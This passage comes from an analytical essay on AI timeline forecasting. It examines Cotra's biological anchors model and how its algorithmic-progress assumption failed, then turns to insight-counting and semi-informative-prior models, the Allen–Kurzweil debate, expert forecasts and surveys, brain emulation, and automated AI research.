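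Karnofsky also had a good answer about the 20 watts, which Alexander's explainer reproduces. He would take a forecast based on electrical power seriously if AI had improved systematically as it used more power, and if it had begun to show insect-like abilities when it used about as much power as an insect. He thinks computation comes close to meeting those conditions.

*"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, also by Karnofsky, concedes most of the model's other weaknesses. Compute probably isn't the only obstacle, because developers also have to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way for a system to practise the hardest tasks. He expected transformative AI to emerge gradually from narrower products, without one enormous training run. His own probabilities were at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. (His definition is looser than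 Cotra's: in *Forecasting transformative AI* he means AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future".)

A bound is a more modest claim than a date, but it still assumes that the compute-heavy route works, which the two sides dispute. Cotra also didn't use her figures purely as a bound. She thought some considerations made her dates too late and others too early, so she treated the result as a rough central estimate. Many readers remembered the year 2052, and a bound decades later than the true date would have been little help to them.

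Karnofsky defended Moravec by arguing that if transformative AI arrives by about 2040, Moravec's 1988 forecast, though wrong by twenty or thirty years, will look better than the common view of the time, that nothing of the kind was close. The comparison is fair, but it supports only Moravec's rough date, not his reasoning that a computer as fast as the brain would be enough.

### The assumption that failed

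Alexander returned to the forecast in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which relies on John Crox's 2025 assessment of a related model. Tom Davidson built that model in 2023 by adding the effect of AI on AI research to Cotra's framework, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox compared the model's assumptions with Epoch AI's data.

| Yearly growth | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
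| Training compute | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of methods | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Both together | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The 2.8 follows from the two figures below it. Alexander judges that the forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, which is impressive for a report that expected billion-dollar training runs when the most expensive had cost a few million. Cotra and Davidson did not account for training runs getting longer, but about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7, on a logarithmic scale, comes from the efficiency of methods. The forecast of 3.6 seems to reflect the rapid growth in spending that Cotra expected up to 2025. Her assumptions for later years multiply to only about 2.5, so the model's forecast would have fallen further below the measured trends if they had continued.

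She had warned that she had studied this part of the model least. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 network called AlexNet had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. She chose a slower rate for her forecast because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test like this, whereas nobody could yet train a transformative model and measure the improvement. Her reasoning was sensible, but she adjusted the rate in the wrong direction. Alexander's explanation is that AlexNet's performance was an easy target by then, and methods improve faster on hard ones.

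Growth of 30% a year multiplies efficiency by 1.3^10, or about 14, in ten years. Tripling every year multiplies it by 3^10, or about 59,000, so the two assumptions differ by a factor of more than 4,000 after a decade. The unadjusted 16-month halving time would have given a gain of only about 180-fold, so most of the error came from Cotra's source and only a small part from her caution.

The next table repeats the earlier calculation for the genome and medium-horizon anchors, using different rates of progress. It assumes an economy of $20 trillion in 2020 that grows by 3% a year. The second rate is Patel and Han's, and the fourth is the central estimate from Ho and colleagues' benchmark study.

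| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain in ten years | 10^33 FLOP affordable | 3 × 10^34 FLOP affordable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 14 | 2040 | 2045 |
| 1.57-fold | 91 | 2037 | 2040 |
| 3-fold | 59,000 | 2030 | 2032 |
| 6-fold | 60 million | 2027 | 2029 |

An anchor 30 times larger moves the predicted date by two to five years, but a different published rate of progress can move it by more than a decade. Crox reran Davidson's model with the measured growth rates and got 2030.

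Alexander looked for this kind of sensitivity in 2022 and missed it. He changed the anchor weights, spending cap, economic growth, price trend and rate of algorithmic progress all at once, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. But he had assumed faster algorithmic progress together with slower chip improvement and lower spending, so the changes partly cancelled out. Changing one assumption at a time would have shown which one mattered. In his review, Alexander credits the blogger Nostalgebraist with noticing early that the model depended on a few poorly supported numbers, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research with guessing that algorithmic progress would be faster. Hobbhahn also complained that Cotra had used single values for such inputs instead of ranges, which made the result look more certain than it was.

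So progress in methods was the main source of error in a forecast based on compute. Not all of that progress was in design, since the measured rate also includes better data.

### Was it a good forecast?

Alexander concludes that Cotra's framework was largely right but that one bad number made its answer wrong. He notes that AI has kept improving smoothly with effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of methods), and that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has appeared. Yudkowsky had argued that AGI would come before 2050, either because deep learning would work sooner than Cotra thought or because somebody would find something better. Alexander thinks the first is happening.

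Yudkowsky's defenders on the forum LessWrong rejected even this partial defence. They argue that using extra compute to let a model reason at length before answering is exactly the kind of change he had in mind. They point out that GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4 with less than ten times the training compute, whereas earlier generations had each needed about 100 times more. Cotra's model had no term for this use of compute. Alexander thinks the change is relevant but too small to explain the error.

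Their stronger complaint is that some of the anchors have nothing to do with the answer. Rough estimates work when each input is only slightly wrong. If five inputs are each off by about a factor of two in random directions, the errors partly cancel, and the product is typically off by less than a factor of five. That doesn't help if one input is irrelevant. The critics say that a sum made up mostly of worms should have cast doubt on the method that produced it. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel and that removing them hardly changes the result. He is right about the arithmetic, but this also means that the exotic anchors did little except make the estimate look thorough.

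The critics are too generous to Yudkowsky when they treat the matter as settled. He deliberately gave no probabilities, though he admitted that he seemed to expect AGI well before 2050, so nobody can score him as precisely as Cotra. Transformative AI also hasn't arrived yet, so people can check the model's assumptions about growth but not its estimate of how much compute is enough. The date of 2030 matches what many people in the field now expect, but agreement between forecasts doesn't show that either is right.

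Grok 4 provides a partial check on the anchors. If efficiency has tripled every year since 2020, the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used for Grok 4 in 2025 were equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP at 2020 efficiency. That is ten times Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor, yet Grok 4 did not cause anything like an industrial revolution. Alexander goes further and rules out horizons of seconds, because METR's tests show that models already complete tasks that take people hours. But METR measures the length of the tasks a model can finish, while Cotra's horizon measures how much experience it takes to judge a change during training. A model trained on quick feedback could still learn to do long tasks.

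### Making design depend on compute

Replacing 30% with 200% corrects the forecast only if methods keep improving at that rate regardless of what happens to compute. They may not, since there is evidence that transformers gain more over older designs at larger scales. Alexander's 2022 explainer quotes an alternative that Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, proposed in reply to Yudkowsky's essay. Shulman divides progress in software into a part that follows from better hardware and a part that would happen anyway. More compute lets researchers run more experiments and benefit from methods that would be useless on small machines.

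Suppose that a 1% increase in compute improves efficiency by b%, and that other research multiplies efficiency by s each year. If compute grows by a factor of c each year, then

yearly growth in effective compute = s × c^(1+b)

The measured rates are 3.6 for compute and 3 for efficiency, so s × 3.6^b has to equal 3. The possible values range from b = 0 and s = 3, if compute contributes nothing to better methods, to b of about 0.86 and s = 1, if compute accounts for all of the improvement.

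| How much of the efficiency gain follows from compute | Yearly growth if compute grows 3.6-fold | If compute grows 1.5-fold | If compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11-fold | 4.5-fold | 3-fold |
| Half, on a logarithmic scale | 11-fold | 3.1-fold | 1.7-fold |
| All | 11-fold | 2.1-fold | None |

All three versions fit the past equally well. Their predictions will differ only when the growth of compute changes, which could happen fairly soon. If prices keep falling at Cotra's rate, spending on the largest run must grow about 2.7-fold a year for compute to grow 3.6-fold. Starting from her figure of $1 billion in 2025, spending would reach 1% of American GDP by about 2031. Longer training runs could postpone this a little.

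Shulman noted that if compute and research effort always rise together, their history can't show which matters more. He suggested looking at experiments that run old and new software on both old and new hardware, and at moments when the hardware trend changed abruptly. Paul Christiano, who advised Cotra, cited such a comparison for chess. With modern methods, a team could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computation. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of the winning program's computation by far more than 1,000-fold, so hardware looks much more important by that measure. But if the target is the 2015 standard of play, better methods look indispensable, because the old ones basically cannot reach it on any practical machine.

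Mark Xu, another participant in the discussion, explained both results by saying that each method keeps improving over a range of compute, beyond which more compute adds little. New methods extend the range, and researchers usually find them soon after larger machines arrive. If that pattern continues, forecasting hardware also indirectly forecasts design, which is close to what Moravec believed. Vanessa Kosoy, who had raised the difficulty Xu was answering, doubted that one smooth relationship would hold across very different methods. Charlie Steiner thought that better software might change the compute needed for AGI by more than 20 powers of ten, independently of progress in hardware.

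The model's form can therefore be repaired, but nobody has a reliable value for b. The repair also doesn't answer Yudkowsky's main objection, because it changes how fast effective compute grows, not how much is needed. A slowdown in compute growth would help forecasters estimate b. If methods kept improving threefold a year for several years after the largest training runs stopped growing, Shulman's account would be hard to defend. If progress in methods faded too, forecasters would have good reason to base their estimates mainly on hardware again.

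## Can anyone forecast when a missing insight will arrive?

Forecasters can extend a trend in computing power because they can count chips and dollars every year. If machine intelligence depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, they have no such trend to use and must predict a single event from the record of earlier discoveries.

That record is hard to turn into numbers, because insights differ enormously in size. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, replacing LSTMs with transformers gave a 352-fold gain at the scale of 2023, while a better activation function gave a 1.17-fold gain, yet a list of insights would count each as one entry. People also recognise insights late. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer presented it mainly as a way to translate text, and much of its advantage appeared only as computers grew. Even discoverers may not foresee their own discoveries. Wilbur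 Wright later admitted telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903.

### Counting insights

The Median Group, a small research organisation, has tried to forecast when missing insights will arrive. According to *More Insight Timelines*, in 2018 it compiled a list of the insights behind current AI, going back to China's Han dynasty. The group assumed that AI advances by accumulating insights, which it defined as advances in understanding that allow "improvements in capacity without increase in resources expended" (quoted in *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*).

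Epoch AI reviewed the model in 2022. The group fitted a straight line to the discoveries since 1945 that it considered at least as significant as the LSTM. Users then guess what share of the necessary insights researchers have already found, and the model extends the line until it reaches 100%.

A simplified version shows how much the forecast depends on the user's guess about the share of insights already found. Suppose insights have arrived at a steady rate since 1945, 77 years before the review. If researchers have found a share f of the total, finding the rest at that rate will take 77 × (1 − f)/f years. A guess of 50% means another 77 years, which gives a date of 2099. A guess of 80% gives 2041, and 95% gives 2026.

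Users who don't want to guess can choose a Pareto distribution, which allows for the possibility that the full list is very long. In the simplified version, the chance that researchers find everything they need within t years of 2022 is then

P = 1 − (77/(77 + t))^k

A small k means that a very long list is fairly likely. The next table shows the results for three values of k.

| k | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 | Median year |
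|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 7% | 16% | 3177 |
| 1/2 | 14% | 30% | 2253 |
| 1 | 27% | 50% | 2099 |

The first row is close to the Median Group's own result, which Epoch AI reports as an 8% chance by 2050, a 15% chance by 2100 and a median after the year 3000.

The number of insights on the list cancels out with the yearly rate, so the formula depends only on the 77 years and k, an assumption about how much remains unknown. Counting older discoveries also makes the forecast later, although nobody thinks that early work such as Han dynasty mathematics made AGI more distant. If the discoveries from before 1945 equal ten years' worth of modern ones, the 77 becomes 87 and the median in the first row moves 150 years later.

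The straight line is also doubtful. Epoch AI points out that it is too optimistic if researchers have already made the easiest discoveries, and too pessimistic if growing investment speeds up discovery. When its staff averaged several forecasting models, they gave this one a weight of only 3%. A deeper problem is that the group tries to separate insights from resources. The transformer seems to have become more valuable as compute grew, so an insight's contribution can't be measured without specifying how much computing power was available to use it.

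### A chance every year

A second method assigns every year of research the same chance of success instead of counting ideas. If that chance were 1%, the probability of 70 failures in a row since researchers founded the field in 1956 would be 0.99^70, or 49%. At 5% it would be 3%, and at 0.1% it would be 93%. So the failures are evidence against a high constant chance, but they do little to distinguish a low chance from a very low one.

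Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" model, which Epoch AI rated the best of its type, treats the yearly chance of success as unknown and lowers the estimate after every failure. In one version, the chance of success in the next year, after n failures, is 1/(n + 1/p), where p is the chance in the first year. Laplace's rule of succession sets p at one half, which would mean that researchers in 1956 had an even chance of building AGI within a year. The chance of success between now and 2050 is 6% if p is 1 in 300, 12% if p is 1 in 100, and 25% if p is one half.

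That 25% is close to the 27% in the last row of the insight table. When insights arrive at a steady rate and k is 1, the two methods are almost the same calculation, and both depend mainly on how long people have been trying.

The answer also depends on whether tries are counted in calendar years or researcher-years. Seven more calendar years would add only a tenth to the 70 years of failure so far. But if the number of researchers has always grown by 10% a year and continues to, the next seven years will contain about as many researcher-years as the whole history of the field. Davidson's full model combines several versions and gives a probability of 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100.

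None of these versions takes account of what the machines can do. The rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 do not affect the forecast, because the method counts 2026 so far as one more failure, with the same weight as 1974.

### Allen's brake and Kurzweil's reply

In October 2011 the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that insights would become harder to find. Their essay in MIT Technology Review, "The Singularity Isn't Near", answered Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity by 2045. (The singularity is the point at which machine intelligence outruns human abilities so quickly that nobody can predict what follows.)

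AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) sets out Allen's argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three were unlikely by 2045 because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step. He called this the complexity brake. *Existential risk from AI* reproduces a passage in which he and Greaves also wrote that conceptual breakthroughs "don't arrive when predicted".

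Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen had cited only a 2001 essay and did not seem to have read the book he was attacking. He also cited a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold improvement. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Allen's claim that software doesn't improve exponentially was therefore false in at least one field.

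Kurzweil also argued that the brain can't be as complicated as it looks, because the compressed genome takes up only about 50 million bytes. But a short design can still be hard to find, as the Chinchilla rule was.

Fifteen years later, Allen looks mostly right about neuroscience. Researchers still have not completely emulated a worm with 302 neurons, and they don't know how to infer the function of most mammalian neurons from their structure. He was wrong about how much AI depended on that knowledge. He and Greaves thought the crucial software required a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, but engineers have since built programs that write code and prove theorems without one. Kurzweil was right that better methods can produce rapid, measurable gains, though he too expected much of the design to come from studying the brain. His forecast for 2045 can't be checked until then.

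AI Impacts objected that Allen gave no comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI, so readers couldn't tell whether slow progress would be too slow. Economists have since found one way to measure the brake Allen described. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at a steady pace because companies kept hiring more researchers. Research can therefore get harder without slowing progress, as long as the number of researchers keeps growing.

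In Whitfill and Wu's growth model, a value of φ below 1 means that a fixed research effort produces smaller percentage gains as methods improve. Nobody has measured φ for AI well enough to say how quickly those gains shrink.

### Dates from people who expect a new idea

Hassabis, Sutskever, LeCun and Karpathy all think that current systems lack something important, and all have given estimates in years for what they expect. Hassabis and LeCun gave theirs at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and Sutskever and Karpathy gave theirs in interviews with Patel.

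| Who | When | Date | Target | Other statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | January 2025 | Three to five years | A new paradigm to replace language models | In October 2024 he said human-level AI would take years, "if not a decade" |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | About a decade | AI agents that can work like employees | None known |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | 5 to 20 years | A system that learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman | None known |
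| Hassabis | January 2026 | 50% by the end of the decade | A system with all the cognitive abilities people have | He gave the same odds in July 2025 |

Only LeCun's statement is about when an idea will arrive. The others give a date for a finished system, which includes the time needed to develop the idea. LeCun's is also the easiest to check, because he said that within five years nobody sensible would use language models as the central component of an AI system. By his own dates, this should come true between 2028 and 2030. People could still disagree about what "central" means if companies attach world models to language models and sell the combination.

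Sutskever's range of 2030 to 2045 includes both Karpathy's date and the period after Hassabis's. We can learn little from such loose agreement, and none of the four derived his date from a model. Karpathy said that the remaining problems seemed solvable but difficult, and that a decade felt right to him after about fifteen years in the field.

These dates are centuries earlier than the Median Group's median, probably because each man has a candidate in mind, such as JEPA or continual learning, and expects the people already working on it to succeed. An experienced researcher can say something useful about how long a project like that might take. His experience is a much weaker guide if all the current candidates are wrong, because then nobody knows what the project is.

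People who think nothing fundamental is missing give earlier dates. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as predicting that systems broadly better than almost all people at almost everything would exist by 2026 or 2027. So prominent researchers who believe an idea is missing seem to give dates between a few years and two decades later than those who don't.

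Forecasters have moved such dates both later and earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that in 1999 Moravec changed his date from 2010 to 2040. Cotra's biological anchors gave a median of 2052, but by 2022 she had moved her personal median to 2040.

### What the surveys asked

Surveys draw on the intuition of hundreds of people instead of one, but in most of them people estimate when machines will reach some level of ability, not whether an insight is missing.

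One exception is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published with a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, seems to have last surveyed researchers in autumn 2023. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the newest of the three surveys. Its respondents were a standing panel of experts called LEAP, along with superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records at predicting events.

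| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | 475 respondents, 67% academic and 19% corporate | Would scaling up current AI approaches yield AGI? | 76% said "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
| AI Impacts, tasks | 2,778 authors at leading AI venues | When will unaided machines outperform people at every task? | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | The same survey | When could machines fully automate every occupation? | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
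| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel and superforecasters | When will most of the panel agree that AGI exists? | Experts: 80% before 2100 and, if so, a median of 2050; superforecasters: a median of 2047 |

The AAAI question is the closest to one about insight, but it includes no date. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* gives the make-up of the sample, and The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* adds that 53% of the respondents were in North America. The Decoder's headline mentions only language models, but the question covered all current approaches to AI.

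The phrase "current approaches" is vague. Someone who expects a small change to a model's memory to be enough could answer "unlikely", and so could someone who expects a fifty-year search. The survey is also old for such a fast-moving field. AAAI published the results in March 2025, when leading models could solve almost none of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

The AI Impacts survey shows how much the wording of a question affects forecasts. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, since jobs are made up of tasks, yet the median forecast for jobs is 69 years later than the one for tasks. Some of that gap might reflect jobs in which people want a human being, but this seems unlikely to explain seven decades. The median for tasks also moved 13 years closer in about one year, from 2060 in the 2022 survey. Both questions were about when machines will reach these abilities,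 not when a missing insight will arrive.

Under the Forecasting Research Institute's demanding definition, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the institute's median date is not directly comparable with Hassabis's. The institute has also warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

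A comment on *Introducing LEAP* explains that the institute asked its panel free-text questions, for example to list AI's cognitive limitations, and then turned the most common answers into a question for the next round. This could bring forecasts closer to the missing idea. Forecasts about particular limitations are also easier to check than forecasts about AGI. But they still predict when AI will gain an ability, not when an insight will arrive, because a limitation can also disappear when developers use more compute.

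### A date for copying the brain

If nobody finds the missing idea, people could in principle still copy the brain's design. Epoch AI summarises an older model that gives human brain emulation a 25% chance by 2050 and an 88% chance by 2100, with a median of 2064. The model estimates when there will be enough computing power, a project with enough money to pay for it, sufficiently detailed scans, and enough neuroscience to turn a scan into a working program, and it uses the latest of these four dates as the date of emulation.

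The model treats the four as independent, which makes a large difference. If they are equally likely, each needs an 84% chance of arriving by 2064 for a 50% chance of having all four, since 0.84^4 is about 0.5. If they always arrived together, the chance of having all four would be 84%. They are probably partly correlated, because better scans also help neuroscientists.

This method doesn't avoid the original problem, because its fourth requirement, knowing how a neuron's structure determines what it does, is itself a missing insight. The modeller relied largely on their own judgement to estimate when it would arrive. Computing power has turned out to be the easiest of the four requirements to meet. Epoch AI adds that investors would have less reason to pay for emulation if another kind of AI arrived first.

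### A machine that looks for the insight

An automated AI researcher might find the missing idea itself. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) sets a target of March 2028 for building one. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI successor built without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to make this happen, and OpenAI's date is a target, which is a weaker claim than a forecast.

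The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts an intermediate step, the full automation of coding. Between April and December 2025, it moved its median date later by roughly three to five years. It attributes most of this shift to improvements in how its model represents the automation of AI research, rather than to new evidence. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* separates the model's outputs from the members' overall forecasts, which adjust those outputs for what the model leaves out. This separation is good practice, and it shows that the final dates still rest partly on judgement.

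An automated researcher would invalidate any extrapolation from human research. Suppose AGI needs 20 more insights and people find one a year. Extrapolating that rate gives 20 years. But if an automated researcher arrives after three years, the remaining 17 insights might not take 17 years.

| Effect on the rate of discovery | Years until the last insight |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| 2 times faster | 11.5 |
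| 5 times faster | 6.4 |
| 20 times faster | 3.9 |

The record of human discoveries is the same in every row, so it can't help a forecaster choose between them. The second row shows what a shortage of compute would allow if thinking is a poor substitute for experiments (an elasticity of 0.5, with equal weights). The lottery method has the same problem, because thousands of copies of a program could make more attempts in a year than human researchers made in decades.

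Using forecasts of automated researchers to predict when the insight will arrive may also be circular. If Sutskever is right that models generalise badly, a machine may need the missing idea before it can do original research, so forecasting the automated researcher would already require forecasting the insight. But if much of research consists of trying variations and checking the results, machines without the idea could help to find it. Progress on tasks with automatic checkers doesn't settle which is the case. A better test would be whether an AI system proposes an architecture that people had not considered and that still beats existing ones when scaled up.

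Computing power would still limit the search. The compute used to train Grok 4 was enough to run all the experiments in the original transformer paper about 12 million times, but an automated laboratory would have to choose which of its millions of small results to test at large scale.
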